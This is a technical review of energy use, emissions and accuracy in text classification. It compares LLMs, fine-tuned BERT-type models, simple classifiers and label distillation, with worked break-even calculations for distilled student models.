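DistilBERT used about 11 times as much energy as Naive Bayes and was 1.5 points more accurate. Such comparisons once treated models of this type as the high-energy option. *An energy-based comparative analysis of common approaches to text classification* (2023) compares BERT and its relatives, which it calls large language models, with support vector machines, simple classifiers that find a dividing line between categories. On legal documents, the simple classifiers often performed nearly as well as the larger models while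 using much less power. BERT-type models are now the low-energy option mainly because the models they are compared with have grown so much.

Sada and colleagues also tried sending only the texts on which Naive Bayes was least confident to the LLM. On AG News, sending 24% of the texts gave an accuracy of 0.896, compared with 0.888 for the LLM alone and 0.856 for Naive Bayes alone on the same 500 texts. The lead over the LLM is only four texts, so it may be chance. The saving is more convincing, since the LLM would process only about a quarter of the collection. On Amazon reviews, sending 43% gave an accuracy of 0.972, close to the LLM's 0.978. On 20 Newsgroups, the method offered no worthwhile saving because Naive Bayes alone was already as accurate as the LLM.

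### Test texts that an LLM may have seen before

AG News, Yelp and Amazon reviews have been on the public web for years, so LLMs may have been trained on the test texts and even their labels. If so, the LLMs' accuracy on these datasets is higher than a user could expect on new texts. Zschache and Hartwig raise this possibility for their public datasets, but consider their nuclear waste comments unlikely to be in any training data. Those comments were the only texts on which a simple classifier beat every LLM.

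To test the effect, Sada and colleagues repeated their experiment on tweets about financial news, which people had marked as bearish, bullish or neutral. Naive Bayes scored 0.817, the 27-billion-parameter LLM 0.730 and the 397-billion-parameter one 0.636. They take this as a sign that the LLMs did well on Amazon reviews partly because the reviews were familiar.

That explanation is plausible but not proved, because the new task differs in more than familiarity. Whether a tweet is bullish or neutral depends on a convention shared by the labellers, which Naive Bayes could learn from the training labels but the LLM had to guess. The tweets are also public, so the LLMs may have been trained on them. Sada and colleagues argue correctly that this would have raised the LLMs' scores, so it cannot explain why they did worse.

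### A teacher and its student measured together

Like Sada and colleagues, Zschache and Hartwig trained their classifiers on human labels, so neither comparison covers label distillation. In *LLM-as-an-Annotator*, Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues (2026) measured the energy used by both a teacher model and the students they trained on its labels.

Hellwig and colleagues extracted opinions from reviews of restaurants, hotels, airlines and online courses. For the sentence "The pizza was tasty", the correct answer names the pizza, the category "food in general" and a positive opinion. They used Gemma 3 27B to label between 1,120 and 1,708 training reviews from each of five collections, then trained T5-base, a model with 223 million parameters that writes its answers as text. Everything ran on one RTX A5000, a workstation GPU with 24 GB of memory.

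The table gives the average F1 over the five collections and the energy used to label 1,000 reviews. It covers the experiments with three-part answers, which were the better-performing half, and the student model that used the least energy.

| Worked examples given to the teacher | Teacher's F1 | Teacher's energy | Student's F1 | Student's energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.392 | 703 Wh | 0.398 | 2.5 Wh |
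| 10 | 0.560 | 481 Wh | 0.532 | 2.0 Wh |
| 50 | 0.606 | 1,689 Wh | 0.572 | 1.8 Wh |

The student used 250 to 920 times less energy per review than its teacher and scored at most 3.4 points lower. With no worked examples, it scored marginally higher than the teacher. The energy figures cover only the labelling of new reviews. When Hellwig and colleagues added the energy used to produce the teacher's labels and train the student, the student still used less energy in total for collections of more than about 2,000 reviews.

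The ratio is high partly because Gemma, the teacher, answered five times for every review. The final label kept only what at least three answers agreed on. A program also retried invalid answers up to ten times, which may be why the teacher used more energy with no examples than with 10. If one answer per review had been enough, the energy without examples would have fallen from 703 Wh to about 141 Wh, and the ratio from 285 to 57.

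Gemma probably also handled one prompt at a time. It used about 2,500 joules per review, which would take the GPU 11 seconds at its rated maximum of 230 watts, or about two seconds for each of the five answers. If batching had cut the teacher's energy use by 85%, the most that Walser and colleagues found, and had saved the student nothing, the teacher would still have used about nine times as much energy as the student. Hellwig and colleagues do not name the tool they measured with, so comparing these watt-hours with those of other studies is unreliable. The ratio between the two models is more reliable, since both ran on the same GPU.

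The student model reproduced the teacher's mistakes. When Hellwig and colleagues trained the same small model on human labels for all the training reviews, its F1 was 0.649, almost eight points higher than with the best teacher labels. Both versions used the same amount of energy, so better training labels would have improved accuracy without increasing the electricity used for the labelling itself.

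In *TEXT2GRAPH*, Sarcinelli and Marcacini (2025) also counted the energy of both steps, using CodeCarbon on a desktop computer with an RTX 4090. Llama 3.1 8B labelled a random 10% of the texts in five collections of 2,189 to 25,000 texts each. Two kinds of student model, DistilBERT and a graph network, then labelled the rest. The graph network links each text to similar ones and passes labels along the links. For comparison, Llama also labelled every text.

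Labelling everything with Llama gave the highest F1 on all five collections and used far more energy than either student. The accuracy gap was small for tasks with few categories. On AG News, letting Llama label a larger share of the texts raised F1 by about 0.02 while the energy more than quadrupled. Sarcinelli and Marcacini show the energy only in charts, so the energy per 1,000 labels can't be given reliably.

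They also tried a larger teacher, Llama 3.1 70B. Labelling 10% of the texts with it used more energy than labelling all of them with the 8-billion-parameter model, and the students were no more accurate. The 70-billion-parameter model did not fit in the GPU's 24 GB, even at 4 bits, so part of it ran from main memory, which probably increased its energy use considerably. In Zschache and Hartwig's test on AG News, where both models fitted on H100s, the larger one used 7.9 times as much energy per text. At that ratio, labelling 10% of the texts with the larger model would use about 79% as much energy as labelling all of them with the smaller one. Even on suitable hardware, a large teacher therefore uses a lot of energy to label a tenth of a collection, and it makes more sense when the sample is a much smaller share.

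A random sample can also miss rare categories, which a student trained on that sample cannot learn. The Reuters 52 collection has 2,568 news articles in 52 categories, so a 10% sample contains about 257 articles. In five repetitions, 18 categories never appeared among the labelled articles, and another eight appeared only once.

### Extracting fields from contracts and forms

Walser and colleagues compared ways of extracting several fields from a document, using models of at most 8 billion parameters. None of the systems is a simple classifier, so the study shows how much energy a user can save by choosing among small LLMs. The documents were 337 confidentiality agreements, with fields such as the parties and the date, and 500 scanned registration forms. Text-only models needed a separate program, Tesseract or Docling, to turn the pages into text, while vision-language models read the page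 images directly.

The table gives energy per 1,000 documents, calculated from their energy per page and the average of 5.87 pages per contract and 1.83 per form. The energy includes the conversion to text. Accuracy is the share of the answered fields that matched exactly.

| Documents | Model and input | Accuracy | Wh per 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Qwen3 0.6B, text from Docling | 56.0% | 14 |
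| Contracts | Qwen3 4B, text from Docling | 75.4% | 29 |
| Contracts | Qwen3 4B, text from Tesseract | 76.9% | 46 |
| Contracts | Qwen3-VL 4B, page images | 70.1% | 48 |
| Forms | Qwen3-VL 2B, page images | 65.1% | 14 |
| Forms | Qwen3-VL 4B, page images | 65.6% | 22 |
| Forms | NuExtract 2.0 4B, page images | 78.3% | 33 |
| Forms | Qwen3 4B, text from Docling | 56.1% | 36 |

On contracts, the text-only model was more accurate and used less energy than the vision-language model of the same size. The reverse was true on forms, where the position of a word on the page carries meaning. Model size mattered less than choosing the right type of model for the document. On forms, the 8-billion-parameter vision-language model was 6.2 points more accurate than the 2-billion-parameter version but used 4.4 times as much energy.

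NuExtract, a model built for extraction, was 12.7 points more accurate on the forms than the general-purpose model of the same size and used about 1.5 times as much energy. Another specialised model, Arctic-TILT, scored 92% on the contracts. Its developers had trained it on that collection, probably including part of the test set, so Walser and colleagues excluded the result from their ranking. Arctic-TILT scored 65% on the forms, which it had not been trained on.

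Their accuracy measure ignores fields that a model leaves blank, so a model can score well while missing many values. The researchers also publish an F1 score that penalises omissions. It is a better basis for comparing models when complete records matter.

### Emissions estimated from another model

Garg, Gaba and colleagues (2026), in *Emissions and Performance Trade-off Between Small and Large Language Models*, report the largest differences of any of these studies, with up to 13,000 times lower emissions for small models. They compared fine-tuned models of up to 250 million parameters with three LLMs on six tasks, two of which amount to labelling. These are the results for sorting Yelp reviews into positive and negative:

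| Model | Accuracy | Grams of CO2 per 1,000 labels | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA, 14 million parameters | 0.95 | 0.1 | Tracked during the run |
| DistilBERT, 66 million | 0.95 | 0.8 | Tracked during the run |
| DistilRoBERTa, 82 million | 0.96 | 70 | Tracked during the run |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 270 | Estimated |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.94 | 820 | Estimated |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.84 | 1,370 | Estimated |

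Garg and colleagues tracked the small models with eco2AI, a software package similar to CodeCarbon. They did not measure the LLMs. They started from an outside estimate that one GPT-3 query causes 4.32 grams of CO2, assumed that a query has 100 tokens, and divided by GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. This gave a rate per token and per billion parameters, which they multiplied by each LLM's active parameters and by an assumed 150 tokens per review:

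4.32 g ÷ 100 tokens ÷ 175 = 0.000247 g

0.000247 g × 7.3 × 150 tokens = 0.27 g per review for Mistral 7B

The estimate of 0.27 grams per review for Mistral is far too high for current hardware. At the world average of 475 grams per kWh, it corresponds to about 570 Wh per 1,000 labels. Zschache and Hartwig measured 24 Wh per 1,000 labels on Yelp reviews for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, and that run was probably unbatched. Even at West Virginia's 893 grams per kWh, the estimate for Mistral would be about 13 times the measured figure for Llama.

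The tracked figures are also doubtful. DistilRoBERTa appears to emit 87 times as much as DistilBERT, although it does the same job and has only a quarter more parameters. The cause is more likely to be a difference in how the two programs ran, or an error in very short measurements, than the models themselves. The ratio of 13,000 compares an inflated estimate with a doubtful measurement, so it is not good evidence of how much energy a user would save.

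The accuracy results are more useful because they do not depend on the emissions method. On the Yelp reviews, the fine-tuned models matched or beat all three LLMs. The other task was to label whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Two small models with about 200 million parameters scored 0.88, compared with 0.80 for the best LLM. ELECTRA, the smallest model, scored 0.36, about the same as guessing among the three answers. A model large enough for sentiment may therefore be too small for a task that requires comparing two sentences.

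### Scores that combine accuracy and carbon

*Don't Look Up* (Palicki and Bravo, 2025), presented at the COMPTEXT conference, compares word lists, trained classifiers and locally run LLMs on political documents. The LLMs judged sentiment well, coming close to human raters, but had a high environmental impact. Models built for the task were more accurate at sorting documents into several categories and finding names in them, and had a low environmental impact. This resembles Zschache and Hartwig's results, where the LLMs were furthest ahead on reviews.

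The study also introduces a CO2-adjusted F1 score, which lowers a model's F1 according to its emissions. Mistral-Nemo, with 12 billion parameters, scored higher on this measure than a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters. The DeepSeek model was distilled from a reasoning model, so its poor score may be due as much to the length of its reasoning as to its size.

A single score makes models easy to rank, but the ranking depends on how the formula weighs accuracy against emissions. Sarcinelli and Marcacini divided F1 by energy and then rescaled the results. Dividing by energy strongly favours models that use almost none. On Zschache and Hartwig's nuclear waste comments, the classifier that counted letter sequences had an accuracy of 0.41 and used roughly 0.0001 Wh, while the classifier on sentence embeddings had an accuracy of 0.57 and used 0.12 Wh. Dividing accuracy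 by energy gives the less accurate classifier a score several hundred times higher, although the energy it saves for 1,000 labels would run a 10-watt bulb for less than four minutes.

Subtracting a penalty for carbon avoids this problem but makes the ranking depend on the power grid. Suppose a score takes off 0.001 for every gram of CO2e per 1,000 labels. On AG News, Llama 3.1 70B would lose 0.004 in Vermont and 0.152 in West Virginia:

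| | Accuracy | Score in Vermont | Score in West Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on embeddings | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.876 | 0.728 |

The LLM has the better combined score in one state and the worse score in the other, even though neither model has changed. With a penalty twenty times larger, it would have the worse score in both. A combined score is informative only if the reader knows the formula, agrees with the weight it gives to carbon, and has the underlying accuracy and energy figures.

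*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares BERT-type classifiers with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on F1, response time and price, but not energy. It plots these measures against each other to find the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which no alternative is better on one measure without being worse on another. The classifiers were competitive, and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. However, they had between 25,000 and 560,000 labelled training texts, far more than most labelling projects can supply.

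The same approach works with energy. On Zschache and Hartwig's Yelp reviews, these are the models on the frontier, leaving out simple classifiers with an accuracy below 0.43:

| Model | Accuracy | Wh per 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on embeddings | 0.43 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.60 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.67 | 184 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.68 | 191 |

The other eight LLMs, including all four reasoning distillates, are excluded because a frontier model was at least as accurate as each of them and used less energy. The choice among the frontier models depends on how the user weighs accuracy against energy. Moving from Qwen 2.5 7B to the 72-billion-parameter version would give about 80 more correct labels in every 1,000 and use another 168 Wh, or about 2 Wh for each additional correct label.

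## When a distilled model repays the energy spent on making it

Label distillation uses energy before the student labels its first document, because the teacher has to label a sample and a GPU has to train the student. For a small collection, this preparation can take more energy than the teacher would have used to label everything. The break-even volume is the collection size at which distillation and labelling everything with the teacher use the same total energy.

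### The formula

Four quantities determine it:

- N, the number of documents the teacher labels so that the student can learn from them
- E, the energy used to train the student
- t, the energy the teacher uses per document
- s, the energy the student uses per document

For a collection of M documents, the two routes use:

teacher labels everything: M × t

label distillation: N × t + E + M × s

Distillation uses less energy when M × t is larger than N × t + E + M × s. Moving the M terms to one side gives:

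M > (N × t + E) ÷ (t − s)

This version has the student label the whole collection, including the N documents that the teacher has already labelled. If the researcher keeps the teacher's labels for those, the threshold is slightly lower, at N + E ÷ (t − s). When s is tiny compared with t, both versions come close to:

M ≈ N + E ÷ t

The term E ÷ t is the number of documents the teacher could have labelled with the electricity used for training. The threshold cannot be lower than N, because the teacher would finish labelling a collection of N documents before training starts.

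Hellwig and colleagues' threshold of about 2,000 reviews fits this pattern. Their teacher model used so much energy per review that the threshold was only a few hundred reviews above the number it had labelled.

The teacher usually labels only a small sample of the collection. In their simple distillation baseline, Sonthalia and colleagues gave the teacher a budget of five million tokens, enough to label 9,412 of the 2.62 million pairs (0.36%) in the product-search task. They held back a tenth of the labels to choose the best version of each student, and trained every student three times. A full account of such a project would include all the training runs in E, not only the one that produced the final model.

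### A worked case: clinical notes

Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes*, published the energy figures needed for a rough calculation. They trained several Llama models and BERT to find medical problems, tests, drugs and other treatments in clinical notes, and details such as dosage. They used NVIDIA A100 GPUs and estimated energy from average GPU power, so the figures leave out the energy used by the rest of the machine.

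| | Llama-3-70B | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to label 175 test notes | 0.81 kWh | 0.03 kWh |
| Energy per 1,000 notes | 4,629 Wh | 171 Wh |
| Energy to train on 1,413 notes | 101.2 kWh | 15.7 kWh |
| F1 for finding terms, main source of notes | 0.932 | 0.921 |
| F1 for finding terms, hospitals not in the training data | 0.872 | 0.798 |

Suppose that Llama had supplied the labels for the 1,413 training notes:

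t = 0.81 kWh ÷ 175 = 4.63 Wh

s = 0.03 kWh ÷ 175 = 0.17 Wh

N × t = 1,413 × 4.63 Wh = 6.54 kWh

M = (6.54 + 15.7) kWh ÷ (4.63 − 0.17) Wh ≈ 5,000 notes

The shortcut N + E ÷ t gives a break-even point of 4,800 notes. Labelling 2,000 notes would take 9 kWh with Llama alone and 23 kWh with the distilled route. For 100,000 notes, the figures would be 463 kWh and 39 kWh.

The calculation assumes that Llama labelled the training notes, although people did. A BERT model trained on Llama's labels would probably be less accurate than the table shows, but training it would take about as much energy. Anyone who already has 1,413 human-labelled notes does not need the formula. Training BERT on them takes 15.7 kWh, while training Llama takes 101 kWh, so BERT uses less energy from the first note.

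The energy used per note also varies by source. Llama took about 23 seconds per note for one source and 81 for another. Most of the training notes came from a source whose notes took longer to label than the average test note, so labelling them would have used closer to 8.3 kWh than 6.5 kWh, and the threshold would be about 5,400.

Two features of the study are unusual for bulk labelling. Llama had to write out each sentence with tags around the medical terms, which takes far more output than a category name. And BERT's training was slow, at 97 GPU-hours for 20 passes through 1,413 notes in batches of four. The BERT training runs in *EURO-5K* took only about 0.014 kWh each. This table shows how many documents training adds to the threshold (E ÷ t) at each of those training costs:

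| Teacher's energy per 1,000 documents | Training uses 0.014 kWh | Training uses 15.7 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Wh (8-billion-parameter LLM, short labels, large batches) | 4,700 | 5.2 million |
| 250 Wh (70-billion-parameter LLM, short labels, one at a time) | 56 | 63,000 |
| 4,629 Wh (the clinical notes) | 3 | 3,400 |

The threshold can therefore reach millions of documents if the teacher is efficient and the training is wasteful. If training uses little energy, the threshold is seldom much more than a few thousand documents above N.

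### Energy measured at each stage

Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, measured the energy used in each stage of distillation. They used a 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 teacher to train OLMo-2 students with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on one H100. The students were LLMs that write text, not classifiers, and the tasks were following instructions, solving mathematics problems and writing code. Lambert and Luccioni read GPU power through NVML twice a second and used CodeCarbon for the CPU.

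The researchers compared three ways of training each student. Plain fine-tuning used the dataset's own answers. The second method trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens, which had been stored beforehand. In the third, the teacher wrote new answers and the student trained on those, which is the closest of the three to label distillation. All energy figures are in kWh. Quality is the average share of the teacher's score that the student reached on five benchmarks.

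| | 1B student | 7B student | 13B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain fine-tuning** | | | |
| Student training | 6.30 | 18.45 | 33.15 |
| Total | 7.00 | 19.50 | 34.60 |
| Quality | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| **Teacher's probabilities** | | | |
| Teacher's work | 11.00 | 11.00 | 11.00 |
| Student training | 5.20 | 16.35 | 30.05 |
| Total | 16.90 | 28.40 | 42.50 |
| Quality | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| **Teacher's written answers** | | | |
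| Teacher's work | 10.60 | 10.60 | 10.60 |
| Student training | 5.35 | 16.60 | 28.65 |
| Total | 16.65 | 28.25 | 40.70 |
| Quality | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The totals include 0.37 kWh for preparing the data and 0.33 to 1.08 kWh for testing. Distilling the smallest student took about 2.4 times as much energy as plain fine-tuning and improved quality by one or two points. For the larger students, the distilled versions used more energy and were worse.

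Training itself took slightly less energy with a teacher, because the students stopped improving sooner. The teacher's work can therefore pay for itself if enough students share it:

students needed = teacher's energy ÷ (plain training energy − distilled training energy)

For the 13B student and written answers, this is 10.60 ÷ (33.15 − 28.65), or about 2.4. The table's other values give:

| | 1B student | 7B student | 13B student |
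|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probabilities | 10.0 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Teacher's written answers | 11.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 |

Training a third 13B student would thus recover the energy used to generate the teacher's written answers, but with 1B students it would take twelve. The results for small students are sensitive to measurement error because they are calculated by dividing by a small difference. An error of 0.3 kWh in the gap between the two 1B training runs could change the estimate of 11.2 students to as few as 8.5 or as many as 16. For the larger students, the user would still have a worse model than plain fine-tuning gives, even after recovering the energy.

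Lambert and Luccioni also give a formula for repaying the energy through use, when a distilled student replaces a larger model:

tokens needed = extra energy to make the student (kWh) × 3,600,000 ÷ (larger model's joules per token − student's joules per token)

They estimated 0.27 joules per token for the 1B model, 0.68 for the 7B and 1.44 for the 13B. Take the 16.65 kWh for a 1B student trained on written answers, and suppose that it replaces a 13B model that needs no further training:

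16.65 × 3,600,000 ÷ (1.44 − 0.27) ≈ 51 million tokens

That is about 170,000 documents of 300 tokens. Against a 7B model, the threshold would be 146 million tokens, or about 490,000 documents. These thresholds apply only if the smaller model does the job equally well, and none in this study did. The distilled 1B models kept about 70% of the teacher's quality, compared with 90% for a 7B model with ordinary fine-tuning. A classifier with one narrow task is more likely to match a larger model than an LLM tested on five broad benchmarks is.

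The teacher's share of the energy should also be smaller in label distillation, because the teacher writes short labels instead of full answers. Judging by their sweeps, Lambert and Luccioni's full set had about 7,000 prompts. That implies roughly 1.5 Wh per written answer, hundreds of times the energy of a short label. They found that using fewer prompts reduced energy predictably, with comparable quality.

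Preliminary experiments can use more energy than everything in the table. The whole study took about 2,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 1,300 kWh at an assumed 650 watts, which is 30 times as much as the most energy-intensive single run. A labelling project that tries dozens of settings before choosing a student model should count the energy used by all of them.

### Why batching raises the threshold

Attieh, Mickus and colleagues (2026), in *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?*, calculated break-even volumes for machine translation. They trained a teacher with 209 million parameters on a V100 and distilled it into students of 65 and 16 million. For English to Icelandic, the largest of their three language pairs, these are the numbers of translated tokens above which the student caused lower emissions than the teacher:

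| Student and method | One sentence at a time | Batch size 256 | Batch size 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16M, trained on the teacher's best translations | 0.60 million | 387 million | 1.60 billion |
| 16M, trained on the teacher's word probabilities | 0.44 million | 285 million | 1.18 billion |
| 65M, trained on the teacher's most confident predictions | 0.67 million | 733 million | 2.51 billion |
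| 65M, trained on the teacher's word probabilities | 1.00 million | 1.09 billion | 3.75 billion |

Batching raised the threshold by a factor of 650 to 3,700. Making the student takes a fixed amount of energy, and each token it translates saves the difference between the energy the teacher and the student would use. If the teacher uses 100 units per token and the student 20, each token saves 80. If batching cuts both models' energy use by a factor of 1,000, the student still uses a fifth as much as the teacher, but each token saves only 0.08 units. The student must then translate 1,000 times as many tokens to save the energy spent on making it.

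The effect is smaller in label distillation, because the teacher can also label the training sample in batches. In the formula N + E ÷ t, a lower t raises only the second term. If batching cut the energy per clinical note by a factor of ten for both models, the threshold would rise from 5,000 notes to about 37,000.

An inefficiently run teacher makes distillation appear to recoup its energy too soon. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Knowledge-free Weak Supervision*, a study of clinical text, Llama 2 13B took 147 GPU-hours to label 505 hospital discharge summaries, a median of 16 minutes each. The researchers projected that labelling all 59,652 summaries in the collection would take 727 days on one A100, compared with about 18 hours for a BERT-type model. Hu and colleagues spent 97 GPU-hours training BERT. In that time, a teacher as slow as the Llama model would label about 330 notes,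 while their own teacher would label about 7,700.

Attieh and colleagues count emissions, including those from making the GPU, and this affects their thresholds. They assume Finnish electricity at 33 grams of CO2e per kWh, a PUE of 1.24 and 150 kg for manufacturing one V100. They also assume that a GPU is active 80% of the time in training and 20% when it serves translations, so each hour of translation carries four times as much of the manufacturing emissions. With a V100 drawing its rated 300 watts, the calculation is:

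electricity: 0.3 kW × 1.24 × 33 g ≈ 12 g per hour

manufacturing: about 4 g per hour of training and 17 g per hour of translation

An hour of translation therefore counts for about 1.8 times as much as an hour of training, although both use the same amount of electricity. Thresholds based on electricity alone would be about 1.8 times as high.

They repeated the exercise with LLMs, using Qwen3 models with 8 and 4 billion parameters to teach one with 0.6 billion. The teachers processed 100,000 sentence pairs for each language. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter teacher, with translation quality on the COMET scale, where higher is better:

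| Language and method | Teacher's work | Student training | Break-even | COMET: teacher, student before, student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, translations | 1,048 g | 19 g | 12.3 million tokens | 86.3, 76.1, 77.9 |
| Spanish, probabilities | 1,048 g | 92 g | 13.2 million tokens | 86.3, 76.1, 80.8 |
| Icelandic, translations | 854 g | 49 g | 10.5 million tokens | 51.8, 28.3, 48.2 |
| Icelandic, probabilities | 854 g | 80 g | 10.8 million tokens | 51.8, 28.3, 48.0 |

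With the smaller teacher, break-even came at 8.7 to 11.9 million tokens. The first experiment needed billions. The difference is probably because the teachers now processed 100,000 sentences instead of 23 million, and the researchers adjusted an existing student instead of training one from scratch. Only the Icelandic students scored close to their teacher. The Spanish students scored at least five points below theirs, so they would not be a fair replacement at any volume.

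The teacher's work accounted for 90 to 98% of the emissions from making these students, but only 29% of the energy in the clinical-notes calculation. The choice of teacher matters most when its work causes most of the emissions or energy use. In *PersianAnonymizer* (2026), three LLMs marked personal details in the same 225,000 messages on identical machines, each with eight H200 GPUs. DeepSeek-V3 took 92 minutes (12.3 GPU-hours), Qwen3-235B took 36 minutes (4.8 GPU-hours) and GPT-OSS-120B took 16 minutes (2.1 GPU-hours). If every GPU had drawn its maximum of 700 watts, they would have used 8.6, 3.4 and 1.5 kWh respectively.

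A large teacher also has to compete with a small LLM that labels everything, which used less energy in Sarcinelli and Marcacini's test. To check for this, the formula needs two teacher values:

M > (N × t of the large teacher + E) ÷ (t of the small LLM − s)

### How much of the teacher's own training to count

Training the teacher also used energy, and Attieh and colleagues describe three ways of assigning it to the student. If the developers trained the teacher only to make this student, they assign all of it to the student. If the teacher produces K students, they assign 1/K to each. They count none of it for a ready-made teacher such as Qwen3, because they had no reliable figure for its training.

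The choice often makes no difference. If the alternative to distillation is to run the same teacher on the whole collection, both routes need the teacher, and its training cancels out. It matters when the alternative does not involve that teacher. The clinical notes show the difference. Hu and colleagues used 101.2 kWh to fine-tune Llama for the task. Against the same fine-tuned Llama, the student breaks even at 5,000 notes, as before. Against a ready-made Llama that labels notes without any fine-tuning and uses the same energy per note, the student has to repay the fine-tuning too:

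(6.54 + 15.7 + 101.2) kWh ÷ 4.46 Wh ≈ 27,700 notes

A distilled model uses as much energy per document as a model of the same size trained without a teacher. Compared with that model, it never recovers the energy spent on the teacher, however many documents it labels, so the extra energy is justified only if distillation improves accuracy.

A research group deciding how to label its documents can reasonably leave out the energy used to train a ready-made LLM, since its decision does not change how much the developer has already used. Leaving it out is less satisfactory in an account of the technology's total footprint. Zschache and Hartwig point out that even if a developer published the training energy, nobody would know how many users to divide it among. They left training out of their comparison for both the LLMs and the small classifiers.

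### Reusing labels and changing categories

The N × t term shrinks if several projects share one set of teacher labels. Lambert and Luccioni recommend storing and publishing such labels, with a record of how the teacher produced them and how much energy it used. Idahl and colleagues have released more than three billion document annotations made with their 4-billion-parameter model. In one run, 3,936 A100s annotated about 500 million documents in 3.5 hours, which is nearly 13,800 GPU-hours. At a rated maximum of 400 watts each, the GPUs used up to 5,500 kWh. Another team that needs the same fields for the same documents can avoid that energy use by reusing the annotations.

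Changing the categories, by contrast, can keep a distilled model from saving energy overall. A person who runs an LLM on every document can edit the prompt, but a student can assign only the categories it was trained on. A new category usually means new teacher labels and another training run, which use another N × t + E of energy, and the documents that the old student labelled do not count towards the new threshold. In the clinical example, a team that revises its categories after every 3,000 notes would never reach the 5,000 it needs.

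Developing the categories also uses teacher energy. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) describes building a collection of French medical texts. An LLM labelled 10,000 documents in each of three rounds to settle on 15 subject categories, before labelling of the training sample began.

### A student that is not a good enough substitute

The formula treats a label from the student as equal to one from the teacher. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, tested what happens when a small classifier learns from an LLM's mistakes. They trained RoBERTa on labels from people and on labels from Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, five times for each set of labels. These are the average accuracies with the 7-billion-parameter teacher:

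| Task | Human labels | Teacher's labels | Teacher asked several times, people settle disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 93.8% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| Product categories | 96.3% | 92.7% | 95.1% |
| Positions in political manifestos | 83.6% | 71.5% | 81.6% |
| Hate speech and offensive tweets | 91.1% | 83.9% | 89.2% |

Performance fell most on the harder tasks and rare categories. The classifiers' predictions also varied more between runs. On the manifestos, 82% of predictions stayed the same in all five runs with human labels, but only 30% did with the teacher's labels.

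Adding more teacher labels soon stopped helping. Lu and Smith explain this by dividing the student's error into sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows, and the teacher's systematic error, which more labels don't reduce. Beyond a certain point, more labels raise the break-even volume without improving the student.

The more successful remedy was to run the teacher on each text several times with different examples in the prompt, and to use a human label whenever its answers disagreed. This recovered roughly 70 to 85% of the lost accuracy on the three harder tasks, but the extra runs use more energy. With five answers per note, the clinical threshold would rise from 5,000 to about 10,900 notes. Teachers of 3 and 7 billion parameters are small by current standards, and a stronger one would pass on fewer errors but have a higher t.

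Errors carry over from teacher to student even when the teacher is good and the training sample is very large. *CHSM8* (2026) labelled playing style in millions of chess games. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma model labelled about 7.5 players' games a second on a machine with four GH200 chips, so the remaining 22.3 million would have taken 830 machine-hours. A one-billion-parameter student, trained on 3.02 million sets of the teacher's labels, took 14 machine-hours. About 4.7% of the teacher's labels and 4.5% of the student's conflicted with the data.

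If the student is reliable on most documents but not all, it can pass the doubtful ones back to the teacher, as in the cascade that Sada and colleagues tested. With p as the share passed back, the threshold becomes:

M > (N × t + E) ÷ ((1 − p) × t − s)

Passing a quarter of the clinical notes back to the large model would raise the threshold from 5,000 to about 6,700. If p is so large that the denominator reaches zero, distillation never saves as much energy as making the distilled model used.

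### Collections of millions and billions

At web scale, a distilled model (the student) saves as much energy as was spent on making it after a tiny part of the job. *Where Does the Signal Live?* gives unusually complete figures, all in H100 GPU-hours. The teachers were two Qwen3 models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters, and the students labelled about 21 million documents for subject, educational quality and density of medical terms. Training each student took 4 to 7 GPU-hours. The last two columns are based on the larger teacher's speed and 7 GPU-hours of training.

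| Label | Teachers' work on the samples | Student on all documents | Larger teacher on all documents | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 182.5 | 9.1 | 4,400 | 910,000 documents |
| Educational quality | 88.0 | 8.0 | 4,000 | 510,000 documents |
| Density of medical terms | 108.4 | 92.5 | 7,600 | 320,000 documents |

Producing all three labels took about 510 GPU-hours with distillation, compared with about 16,000 using the larger teacher alone. At 700 watts per GPU, the GPUs would use at most about 360 kWh and 11,200 kWh, respectively.

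The teachers labelled more documents than necessary. For the subject categories, raising the larger teacher's sample from 90,000 to 490,000 documents took roughly 84 extra GPU-hours and raised the student's F1 only from 0.74 to 0.75. That F1 measures agreement with the teacher, not with people. For educational quality it was 0.66, so the student matches the teacher much less closely on that task.

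The FineWeb-Edu filter is the best-known case. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5. The developers trained the filter's classification head on 410,000 of these scores and tested it on the other 50,000. With a cut-off score of 3, the filter reached an F1 of 82% against Llama's scores. Running it on 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 H100 GPU-hours, or at most 4,200 kWh for the GPUs.

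No one has published how much energy Llama would have needed to label all 15 trillion tokens. At the speed of the larger teacher model that scored the French medical texts for quality, it would have taken about two million GPU-hours. Even at 2,000 tokens per page, the collection would hold 7.5 billion pages, so the 460,000 labelled pages are less than 0.01% of it. Only a small layer needed training, so the distilled model probably breaks even at not far above 460,000 pages.

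An even simpler student would use less energy. According to *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025), fastText, a classifier based on words and short phrases, can process the same 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 CPUs and no GPU. If that machine drew 500 watts, it would use 500 kWh. Its developers say its quality is competitive only under certain conditions.

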